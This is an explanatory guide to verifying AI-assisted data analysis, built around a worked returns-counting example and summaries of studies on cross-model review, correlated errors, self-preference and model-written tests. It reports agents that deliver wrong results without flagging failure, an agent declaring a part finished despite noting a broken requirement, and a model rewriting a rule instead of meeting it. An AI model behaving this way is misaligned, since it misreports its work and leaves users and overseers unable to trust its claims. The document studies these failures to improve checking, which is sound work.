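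Hiding the request made little difference to GPT-5.4 and raised the Gemini models' scores by 2 to 3 points, though Song did not test that change for significance. Song suggests that reviewers look harder for flaws in the piece itself when they can't just compare it with a list of requirements. That would be a poor reason to hide the question from a reviewer of a data analysis, because the error is often that the analyst misread the question.

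### Two reviews by one model or one review by each of two

A different model may be more useful as an additional reviewer than as a replacement. Song paired the first-run reviews and counted the planted errors that at least one review in each pair found.

| Reviews, each given only the piece | Errors found out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by the same model in a fresh session | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
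| Two by the same model in fresh sessions | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |

One model found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two same-model reviews was statistically significant, with a plausible range of about 7 to 22 points. The errors found by different Claude Opus 4.6 sessions also overlapped more with each other than with those found by other models. On average, two Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session.

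GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. When Song paired two GPT-5.4 reviews, they found 76 of 145 errors. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 82 on the same pieces, but the difference was not significant. The mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come largely from adding a better reviewer. Adding a third review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

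The experiment has other weaknesses. Song is its only author. The records of the same-model reviews are unverified, because Claude Code ran the reviews and copied them into files without keeping the raw output. Song threw out one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Nobody checked the automatic matching by hand, and it may have favored some reviewers. In the first run, for example, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the matching relied partly on Korean keywords, which could have lowered Claude's count.

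Song repeated the comparison on older public data in which models had judged whether answers contained errors. Reviews by two different models found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the same model, which is consistent with no difference. The task and models were so unlike those in the main experiment that this result is weak evidence either way.

The advantage of another model also depended on the material. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the fresh Claude session 24.5%. On code, Claude scored 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. These figures come from only ten pieces of each kind, but they give a data analyst no reason to always take code to another company's model.

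Song's two tests on data don't help in choosing a reviewer, because every kind of reviewer got everything right. Models had to identify unusual farm prices in one test and past recessions in the other. Song also had two models review about 600 lines of code that drew charts. Claude reported 15 issues and the other model reported 6, with only 4 in common. Nobody independently checked which of those issues were real.

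Another model can also raise false alarms. Of nearly 2,000 reported problems that matched no planted error, Song's automatic classification identified 136 as claims that some feature or tool did not exist. The reviewing model may have had older training data. If a review flags a Python function in Alex's code as nonexistent, the fact that the code ran is better evidence than the review.

### How often different models make the same mistake

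Combining two models works best if they fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models make the same mistake. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

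Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Products with different names can also make nearly the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

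Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one model's errors wouldn't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that they always made errors on the same questions. Pairs of these models made the same error about 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

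Hossain and colleagues turn the correlation into an effective number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. For the three models, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. This measures how much independent information the reviewers provide, not how accurate their vote will be.

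The correlation can also be converted into detection and false alarm rates. Suppose the first model gets 8% of these choices wrong, a second model chooses without seeing the first answer, and any mismatch counts as a warning. The table compares three possible second models. The last is a small open model that gets 34% of choices wrong, and its errors have a correlation of 0.07 with the first model's. Both figures are close to the averages that Hossain and colleagues measured.

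| Second model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Risk after an all-clear | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 92% | 8% | 0.8% | 50% |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 40% | 4% | 5% | 50% |
| Less accurate, correlation 0.07 | 55% | 33% | 6% | 13% |

With the measured correlation between errors, a matching answer cuts the risk of error only from 8% to about 5%. It would cut the risk to below 1% if the errors were independent. The less accurate model catches more of the errors, but it also disagrees with a third of the correct answers. Its agreement is no more reassuring, so different mistakes alone aren't a good reason to pick a weak reviewer.

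A vote among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

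Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with a Claude model on 46 science questions, but the comparison of shared errors included only 12 questions, too few to rule out coincidence. Some of the shared errors may also come from a faulty answer key. On one question, all four models in the study chose D while the key listed B, which could be a mistake in the key or a misconception the models share.

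### Why another model can still help

Other results seem to contradict this. Tan and colleagues, for example, found that different models seldom made the same self-consistent errors. Both findings can hold because they start from different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. Someone checking an answer needs to know how often the second model repeats the error out of all the questions that the first got wrong:

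chance of a repeated error = chance that the second model is also wrong × chance that the two wrong answers match

Suppose the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions the first one missed, and its wrong answer matches the first model's 60% of the time, as in the first set of questions from Kim and colleagues. The second model then repeats 24% of the first model's errors. If it gives the same wrong answer on every run for only half of these, it consistently repeats 12%. The 40% and the half are invented, but the example shows how a second model can catch most of the errors even when two wrong answers usually match.

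Two models are also more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are few plausible wrong answers. When they choose between two responses and both are wrong, they have made the same choice. Wrong answers to a trivia question match less often because there are many possible ones. Alex's question is closer to multiple choice because "items" can reasonably mean only units, products or orders, so two models could easily pick the same wrong meaning.

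The choice of models to combine also matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses strayed from a reference on 62 tasks. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's deviations was 0.12, while correlations among a group of other models averaged 0.90. The study measured drift rather than wrong answers, so it doesn't show that Claude and Gemini would catch each other's mistakes in a data analysis.

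Some evidence from database queries favors using several models over rerunning one. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) cites results from PET-SQL, an earlier text-to-SQL system. On the Spider benchmark, voting among several models raised accuracy by up to 6.9%, while voting among repeated runs of one model raised it by about 0.8%. The larger gain may come partly from adding better models, as in Song's experiment, and a vote can still be less accurate than the best model in the group.

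Yang and colleagues try to reduce that problem by weighting the votes. Every model starts with a weight of 1, which shrinks each time the model gives a wrong answer, so the better models gradually gain influence. But this requires someone to know which answers were wrong. Otherwise, the system can use whether a query ran successfully, but that does little to detect silent errors. A user who knows the correct results of a few past analyses could apply the same idea informally by checking which model does better on them.

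When Alex's two models disagree, he should find the step where they differ, as he did with repeated runs, rather than just trust the second model. In Gao and Xiao's study, switching from Claude to OpenAI's models would probably have exposed the choice between dollars and shares, but the right choice would still have depended on the purpose of the analysis.

### Whether models favor their own work

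A model may also be too lenient with an analysis because the analysis is its own. Researchers call this self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above output from people or other models. In experiments published in 2024, models trained to recognize their own writing better also favored it more.

A model is right to prefer its own answer if that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where bias is hard to separate from quality. For Alex, the harmful case would be a model that approves its own mistake but would object to the same mistake in someone else's code.

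Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for this with instructions that a program can check. After a model wrote a draft that broke one of the instructions, it had to accept or reject an edit that the program had confirmed would fix the problem. Self-preference was weak or absent across the four models they tested. This suggests that models don't resist a valid correction just because the work is their own, but Alex doesn't yet have a correction to offer.

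More capable models may not judge their own work more fairly. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Any such bias would matter even in the newest models, because their work still needs correcting. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

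Apparent self-preference can also come from shared errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company, and underrated more accurate models by marking their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

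In the same way, a reviewer can approve Alex's 5 without recognizing the code as its own, simply because it reads "items" as units. Hiding who wrote the code may reduce favoritism, but it won't change how the reviewer reads "items".

### Reviewers built into the assistant

Some products can start a second review without the user opening a new conversation. Claude Code, for example, can hand work to a subagent, a separate instance that starts without the earlier conversation. Anthropic recommends this for checking code and other work, and says that an agent is more likely to catch errors in something it did not help produce. Its report gives no measurements to support this. In the closest condition in Song's experiment, a sub-agent did the review in a new session with the original request. This scored slightly below a review in the same conversation, although Song's doubts about those records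 apply here too.

A subagent usually starts without the earlier conversation but keeps the model's habits. Song notes that people working in Claude Code can have another company's agent, OpenAI's Codex, review their code through a plugin from OpenAI. A built-in reviewer helps only if people read its comments, and the biologists using Claude Science mostly just glanced at them.

The instructions to a built-in reviewer matter as much as those Alex would type himself. If the main agent writes them, it may pass on its own misreading, for example by asking the reviewer to confirm that the code "correctly totals the returned items". Anthropic's sample prompt reduces this risk by telling the subagent to compare the code with a separate planning document, check that every requirement is met and report gaps.

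Alex could write a similar document before the analysis starts. It would need only a few lines, including "Count each product once, by `sku`, even if customers returned several units or orders." The main agent and the reviewer would then work from the same definition, and the reviewer could cite it when objecting to code that sums `quantity`.

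## Replacing a request for an opinion with tests on the data

A reviewer that compares code with a written definition still gives an opinion. Instead of writing "Check this", Alex can ask for a calculation whose result could contradict the analysis, such as "Count the different values of `sku` among the returned November orders, and tell me if the count isn't 5." The assistant has to run code on the file to answer, and the code returns 2 instead of 5.

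### What turns a check into a test

A test compares a result with an expectation stated beforehand. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (Peng, 2026) illustrates this with a few lines of code that load a file and average a column. The code runs without error whatever the average is. If the analyst adds a line that stops the program unless the average rounds to 4.6, a run without error confirms that figure. Peng also adds lines that stop the program if the column has missing values or if its median is far from 4.6.

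In this example, the analyst takes 4.6 from an earlier run of the same analysis, so the line records the result but can't show that the result is wrong. The line would test the result if 4.6 came from another source, such as a published report.

A reviewer that can run code on the data does better than one that only reads, but not by much if it also has to decide what to look for. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) had one model attempt 450 financial data tasks up to 16 times each and a smaller model pick the best attempt. The smaller model's picks were right on 38.9% of tasks when it only reasoned about the attempts in text, and on 39.8% when it could run code on the data. A scoring method that was more lenient about fixable mistakes raised the second figure to 40.9%. Taking the most common answer among the attempts gave 38.0%. The gains may look small partly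 because no reviewer can pick a right answer when all 16 attempts are wrong.

The five tests below leave less to the reviewer's judgment, because Alex decides what to compute and what the result should be. They use the same file as before, which has 40 orders, 12 of them from November. Customers returned two of those 12, one for 3 units of product A and one for 2 units of product B. The other figures are invented.

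### State each definition before computing

Before the assistant runs any code, Alex writes down what the important words mean:

> An item is one product, counted once by `sku`. November means an `order_date` from November 1 to November 30. Returned means an `order_status` of "Returned to Seller".

Code that adds up `quantity` now contradicts the first sentence. So does code that counts returned orders, even though it gives the right number here. This is the most direct test for a misread question, but it covers only the words that Alex thinks to define. It also misses problems in the data, because code can follow all three sentences and still leave out returned orders whose status someone typed as "Return to Seller".

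Alex should write the definitions himself. In the experiment by Dutta and Moharir, the model wrote its own plan before each query, and accuracy barely improved.

### Reconcile with a total known from elsewhere

Suppose the finance department's monthly report lists 12 orders for November and the assistant's code also finds 12. Then the file is probably complete and the date filter probably works. If the code found 11, Alex would look for a missing order or a filter that stops a day early. Even a rough total can expose a large error, such as the count of 2 sites in Venkat and Anjali's example, which should have been 213.

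A total tests only the steps that lead up to it. The total of 12 orders can't show whether the code then counted products or units. A total that measures something else can even support the wrong answer. If the warehouse's log shows that 5 units came back, that matches the assistant's 5, and Alex may conclude that he has confirmed the number of products.

A wrong method can also produce the right total. When Dutta and Moharir had the model write queries without a plan, 20 of its 100 answers were correct, but 11 of those came from queries that failed an automatic check of their steps. Some of the 11 may have been valid, because the checker can reject a correct query that is written differently from the reference. But a query that is missing a filter can give the right answer on this month's data and still be wrong next month.

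### Compare row counts before and after a join

A join combines two tables by matching a column they share. Suppose Alex wants to know who supplied the returned products, so the assistant joins the two returned orders to a product list by `sku` and keeps only the rows that match. Alex expects two rows both before and after the join.

| Product list | Rows after the join | Units | Different products |
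|---|---|---|---|
| Lists A and B once each | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Lists A twice | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Leaves out B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lists A twice and leaves out B | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The row count reveals the duplicate in the second line and the missing product in the third. In the last line the two faults cancel out, so the count is still 2 but the analysis has lost a product. Alex should also ask how many `sku` values had no match and how many matched more than once.

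Peng gives an example in which the row count looks right but half the data is missing. Two tables each hold three years of data for one country, but the country is "US" in one table and "USA" in the other. A join that keeps everything returns six rows, and one that keeps only matches returns none. A join that keeps every row of the first table returns three rows, as the analyst expected, but the column from the second table is empty. None of these joins produces an error. Peng solves this by stating the expected number of rows and columns, and whether any values may be missing, before running the join.

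Row counts reveal nothing about a wrong filter earlier in the code or a wrong calculation later.

### Compute a small subset by hand

Alex can open the file in a spreadsheet, filter it to the returned November orders and look at the two rows that remain. He will see two products, which contradicts the 5.

These rows can't distinguish products from orders, because each product appears once. A better subset gives a different answer for every meaning that "items" could have:

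| `sku` | `quantity` | `order_status` |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Returned to Seller |
| A | 1 | Returned to Seller |
| B | 2 | Returned to Seller |

This table has 6 units, 3 orders and 2 products. Alex decides that the answer should be 2, then has the assistant run its unchanged code on these rows. Code that adds up units returns 6 and code that counts orders returns 3, so both fail. The assistant can invent the rows, as long as Alex works out the answer.

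*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) uses the same idea to get help from people who can't read code. Its system shows them a question, such as "How old is the youngest person?", with a small example database and two possible answers, 19 and 23. They choose the right answer, and the system uses that choice to work out which query is correct. Choosing between the queries directly can be hard even for expert programmers.

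A small subset tests the method but not the rest of the data. The invented rows contain no misspelled statuses or missing dates, so Alex should add a few real rows, including some that look odd.

### Reach the figure by a second route

Repeated runs may all use the same method, so Alex specifies a different one. The 12 November orders cover 10 different products. He asks how many of those products have only orders marked "Delivered to Buyer", and the answer is 8. That leaves 2 products with a return, not 5.

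This route can also find the misspelled status. If the file held a return of a third product marked "Return to Seller", the original filter would miss it and still count 2 products. The second route would find only 7 products whose orders were all delivered, leaving 3. Checking why the two counts differ would lead Alex to the spelling.

Two routes can still contain the same mistake. Both use the same file and dates, and if the assistant designs the second route, it may count units again.

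The table shows which tests would expose each of five faults in Alex's analysis. The known total is the finance department's count of November orders, and the second route doesn't use the product list.

| Fault | Definitions | Known total | Row counts | Subset by hand | Second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up units | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counts returned orders | Yes | No | No | If a product repeats | No |
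| Misses "Return to Seller" | No | No | No | If the subset includes one | Yes |
| File lacks some November orders | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Join drops a product | No | No | Yes | If the subset includes it | Yes |

### *Fail Loudly* and its audit of silent errors

Some data analysis agents already include a verification step, but it may be only another opinion. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans an analysis, writes code and runs it. A language model then labels the plan "sufficient" or "insufficient" based on the question, plan, code and output. If the label is "insufficient", the agent adds a step or goes back to an earlier one. Nam and colleagues added this check because earlier agents treated code as correct if it ran successfully.

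In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 580 DS-STAR runs that had scored zero on three data analysis benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting any failure. In one of these runs, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so it paired each of the five entries in one list with all five in the other and produced a tidy table with 25 rows.

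Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a system that checks an agent's steps against records it keeps about the data. RADAR first surveys the files and notes how much of each one it has inspected. The agent has to submit each operation in a fixed form that names its inputs, so RADAR can compare the operation with those records.

One check looks for filter values that don't exist. Suppose the agent has listed every value in a country column and found only "USA" and "Canada". If it then filters for "United States", RADAR rejects the step and returns the values it found. The check applies only when the list is complete:

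0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of different non-blank values in the column, L is the list the agent has seen, and τ is the length of the longest list the software will collect. The condition means L contains every value exactly once. If the agent has seen only a preview, a value missing from it could still appear further down the column, so RADAR allows the filter.

RADAR also rejects column names that don't exist in the tables. If an operation combines two tables with several rows each but doesn't specify how to match them, RADAR prompts the agent for a matching rule or confirmation that it wants every combination. This check would have prevented the 25-row table. When a filter or join returns nothing, RADAR reports the values involved but lets the agent decide, since an empty result can be correct. In another example, a join silently dropped a year of data, and the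 recorded output of the agent's own inspection revealed the gap and guided the repair.

The table compares the two systems on 1,054 tasks, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last three rows are percentages of the results each system delivered.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Results with a silent error | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad join | 12.4% | 3.7% |
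| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Silent errors fell by 29%, mostly because there were far fewer wrong transformations. Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong source or the wrong rows, hardly fell. They made up about 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and about 56% of RADAR's. Software can check whether a filter value exists, but not whether it is the one the user meant.

Even with RADAR, more than a quarter of delivered results were silently wrong. The audit also counted only runs that scored zero, so it left out errors in work that earned partial credit.

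The two systems differ in many ways, so Yan and colleagues also removed parts of RADAR one at a time. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the checks and their feedback, and to 409 without the initial survey of the files' contents. Looking at the data before the analysis helped at least as much as checking the steps, and a user can easily request it in a chat window. Alex could ask for every value of `order_status` and its count before the assistant writes any filter.

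RADAR was also more accurate overall. It scored 0.723 on KramaBench, a benchmark of tasks that require finding the right files, compared with 0.484 for DS-STAR and 0.768 for human experts. On DABStep, the financial benchmark that Qiu and colleagues used, it answered 52.4% of questions correctly, compared with 32.9% for DS-STAR, though DS-STAR did slightly better on the easy questions.

RADAR probably wouldn't catch Alex's error. The `quantity` column exists, the filter value is in the list, there is no join, and the result is a number. If the file contained both "Returned to Seller" and "Return to Seller", either one would pass the check on filter values, and the agent would have to notice that it needed both.

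### Design agents that must measure before they claim

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, November 2026) reported a much larger effect in mechanical design. The study gave agents 13 written specifications for parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. The agents wrote code that built each part as a 3D model, and software measured the model exactly. A silent failure was a valid part that the agent declared finished although it broke at least one requirement.

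Four models attempted every task three times under each set of rules, for 156 attempts per row.

| Rule | Silent failures | Completion claims that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 (14.1%) | 64% |
| Measurements provided, but the agent may claim completion before seeing the latest ones | 14 (9.0%) | 68% |
| The agent must see measurements of its final version before it claims completion | 5 (3.2%) | 96% |

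The measurements included facts such as a hole's radius and depth, but not the required values or whether the part passed. Agents in the last two rows received the same kind of feedback, so the main difference was when they were allowed to say they were done. The fall from 14 silent failures to 5 could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the rise in correct claims is much too large for that. Two of the four models ran under the looser rule three months later than under the strict one, which may also have affected the comparison.

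Requiring the agent to measure didn't guarantee that it would act on the results. One agent built a bushing, a hollow cylinder, with a hole 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm. It noted this in its final reply but still declared the part finished.

Alex could use a similar rule:

> Don't give me an answer until you have run the final code and printed the number of rows after each step, every value of `order_status` with its count, and the number of different `sku` values in the final rows. If you change the code, print them all again.

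He should read the printout himself. In his case it would show 2 rows and 2 different products next to an answer of 5.

Whether the rule would work as well for data analysis depends mainly on the kind of error. The design specifications stated nearly every requirement as a number, so an agent could compare each measurement with the text. One specification, for an L-shaped bracket, had a sentence that could mean the base was either 40 mm or 48 mm deep. On that task, measuring first reduced silent failures only from 6 to 3 out of 12 attempts, while on all the others it reduced them from 16 to 2 out of 144. An engineer graded a sample of the parts without seeing the software's verdicts. The engineer read the sentence the other way and approved 9 of the 13 brackets counted as silent failures under the three setups in the main comparison.

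Those counts are small, but they fit the pattern in *Fail Loudly*, where measurement removes most errors that conflict with a stated requirement but helps much less when the requirement has two meanings. Data questions usually leave more unstated than engineering specifications do, so Alex will probably benefit less until he has written his definitions. Nobody has tested this pattern directly on data analysis.

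### Tests that share the misreading

If Alex asks the assistant to write the tests, it may repeat its mistake in them. A test for the returns analysis might check that the answer equals the sum of `quantity` for returned November orders. Both are 5, so the test passes.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied an extreme version of this problem. They trained a small model to read "at most n" as "fewer than n", then had it write tasks and programs to solve them, using each program's output as the answer key. In the first round, the key repeated the misreading on all 431 tasks involving the phrase that the researchers could check. After further training on such keys, the model correctly answered at most 3% of test questions that depended on the phrase. Training on keys from a copy of the model without the misreading raised this to between 23%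 and 58%.

That result is almost inevitable, since running a program can't show that it answers the wrong question. The researchers also asked the model for a kind of case missing from its tasks. It produced none in 2,061 checkable tasks, and it often changed the written rule instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". Alex should therefore check that the assistant's tests still use his definitions.

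Ordinary mistakes also carry over into tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked the same models to write tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty code was already in the conversation, and about 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new conversation. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests didn't close the gap.

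Alex should therefore ask for tests before the analysis, or in a fresh session that sees his question and definitions but not the code. Even then, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find, so tests may catch a larger share of everyday mistakes.

The source of the expected answers matters more than who chooses the test cases. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared how often models' programs passed the models' own tests and a benchmark's real tests. The pass rate was up to 40% higher on the models' own tests when the models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, but at most 5% higher when they chose the inputs and a correct solution produced the outputs. The models' own tests still caught some errors.

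Tests written by a model can also raise false alarms. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by models and found that 28 checked for something the instructions did not require. If one of the assistant's tests fails, Alex should check whether the test is right before he changes the analysis.

People are not very good at judging tests, which limits how much it helps with these problems to have the user approve each one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge model-written rules that a function's result was supposed to satisfy. The programmers judged 74% of the correct rules accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations didn't improve their accuracy overall, and poor explanations made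 them more confident than no explanation. A busy analyst could easily approve a rule like "The answer equals the total returned quantity".

In the user study in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who confirmed or rejected test cases were more likely to judge AI-written code correctly than people who had no test cases, and they reported less mental effort. Perhaps concrete cases are easier to judge, since it is easier to see that three particular orders contain two products than to find the flaw in a general rule.

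Alex's check is safer still if he works out the expected values himself. He should give the assistant his definitions at the start, because it needs them to write the right code. He should work out the values before he sees the assistant's answer, so that the 5 doesn't influence him, and share them only after it has answered, because otherwise it may just fit its answer to them.

Alex's own expectation can also be wrong. A mismatch between his number and the assistant's shows only that one of them needs investigating.

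### Choosing a check by stakes and type of error

No study has tested a complete procedure for choosing among these checks. The evidence supports starting with the meaning of the question, because the automatic methods deal with it least well:

1. Write down what each important word means. If Alex can't, he should ask whoever needs the number.
2. Decide what a wrong answer would cost, and whether anyone would notice it in time to correct it.
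3. Look at what the code does, and choose tests for those steps. A join needs row counts, for example, and a filter needs a complete list of values.
4. If a test fails, find out whether the test or the analysis is wrong. After any change to the code, run all the tests again.

The next table suggests a minimum for each combination of stakes and likely error. Each column includes the checks to its left.

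| What could be wrong | A rough figure for personal use | Colleagues will act on it | Costly or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in the code, with a clear question | Self-check | Small subset by hand | Second route |
| The data, such as spellings, gaps or duplicates | List of values and row counts | Known total | Person who maintains the data |
| The meaning of a word or column | Written definition | Confirmation from whoever asked | Person who knows the data reviews the definition and the rows |

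A self-check is enough when a mistake would do little harm, the question states every condition, and the assistant can compare the code with each one. For example, it can check whether the code covers all of November. An all-clear is much weaker evidence when the likely error is a misreading, because a check that misses most misreadings barely lowers the risk.

Tests are worth adding when someone else will rely on the number, or when the analysis combines files, cleans up text or drops incomplete rows. Most take a few minutes. If Alex will run the analysis every month, he can save the tests with the code so that a new spelling or a duplicate in the product list stops the program instead of changing the answer.

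Someone who knows the data has to check the analysis when the meaning of the data isn't written down, when the use of a column may have changed over the years, when there is no outside total to compare against, or when two tests disagree and nobody can explain why. More runs or another model may turn up possible reasons, but they can't supply a fact that only people at the company know.

Alex's number falls in the middle or right-hand column, depending on what the company does with it. If the company only uses it to choose which products to inspect, he can confirm the definition with the person who asked and check the rows by hand. If the company might drop a supplier because of it, someone who handles returns should check it too. That person doesn't need to read the code. Alex can show them the definition and the two returned orders, and ask whether these are the products they mean and whether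 any returns are missing.
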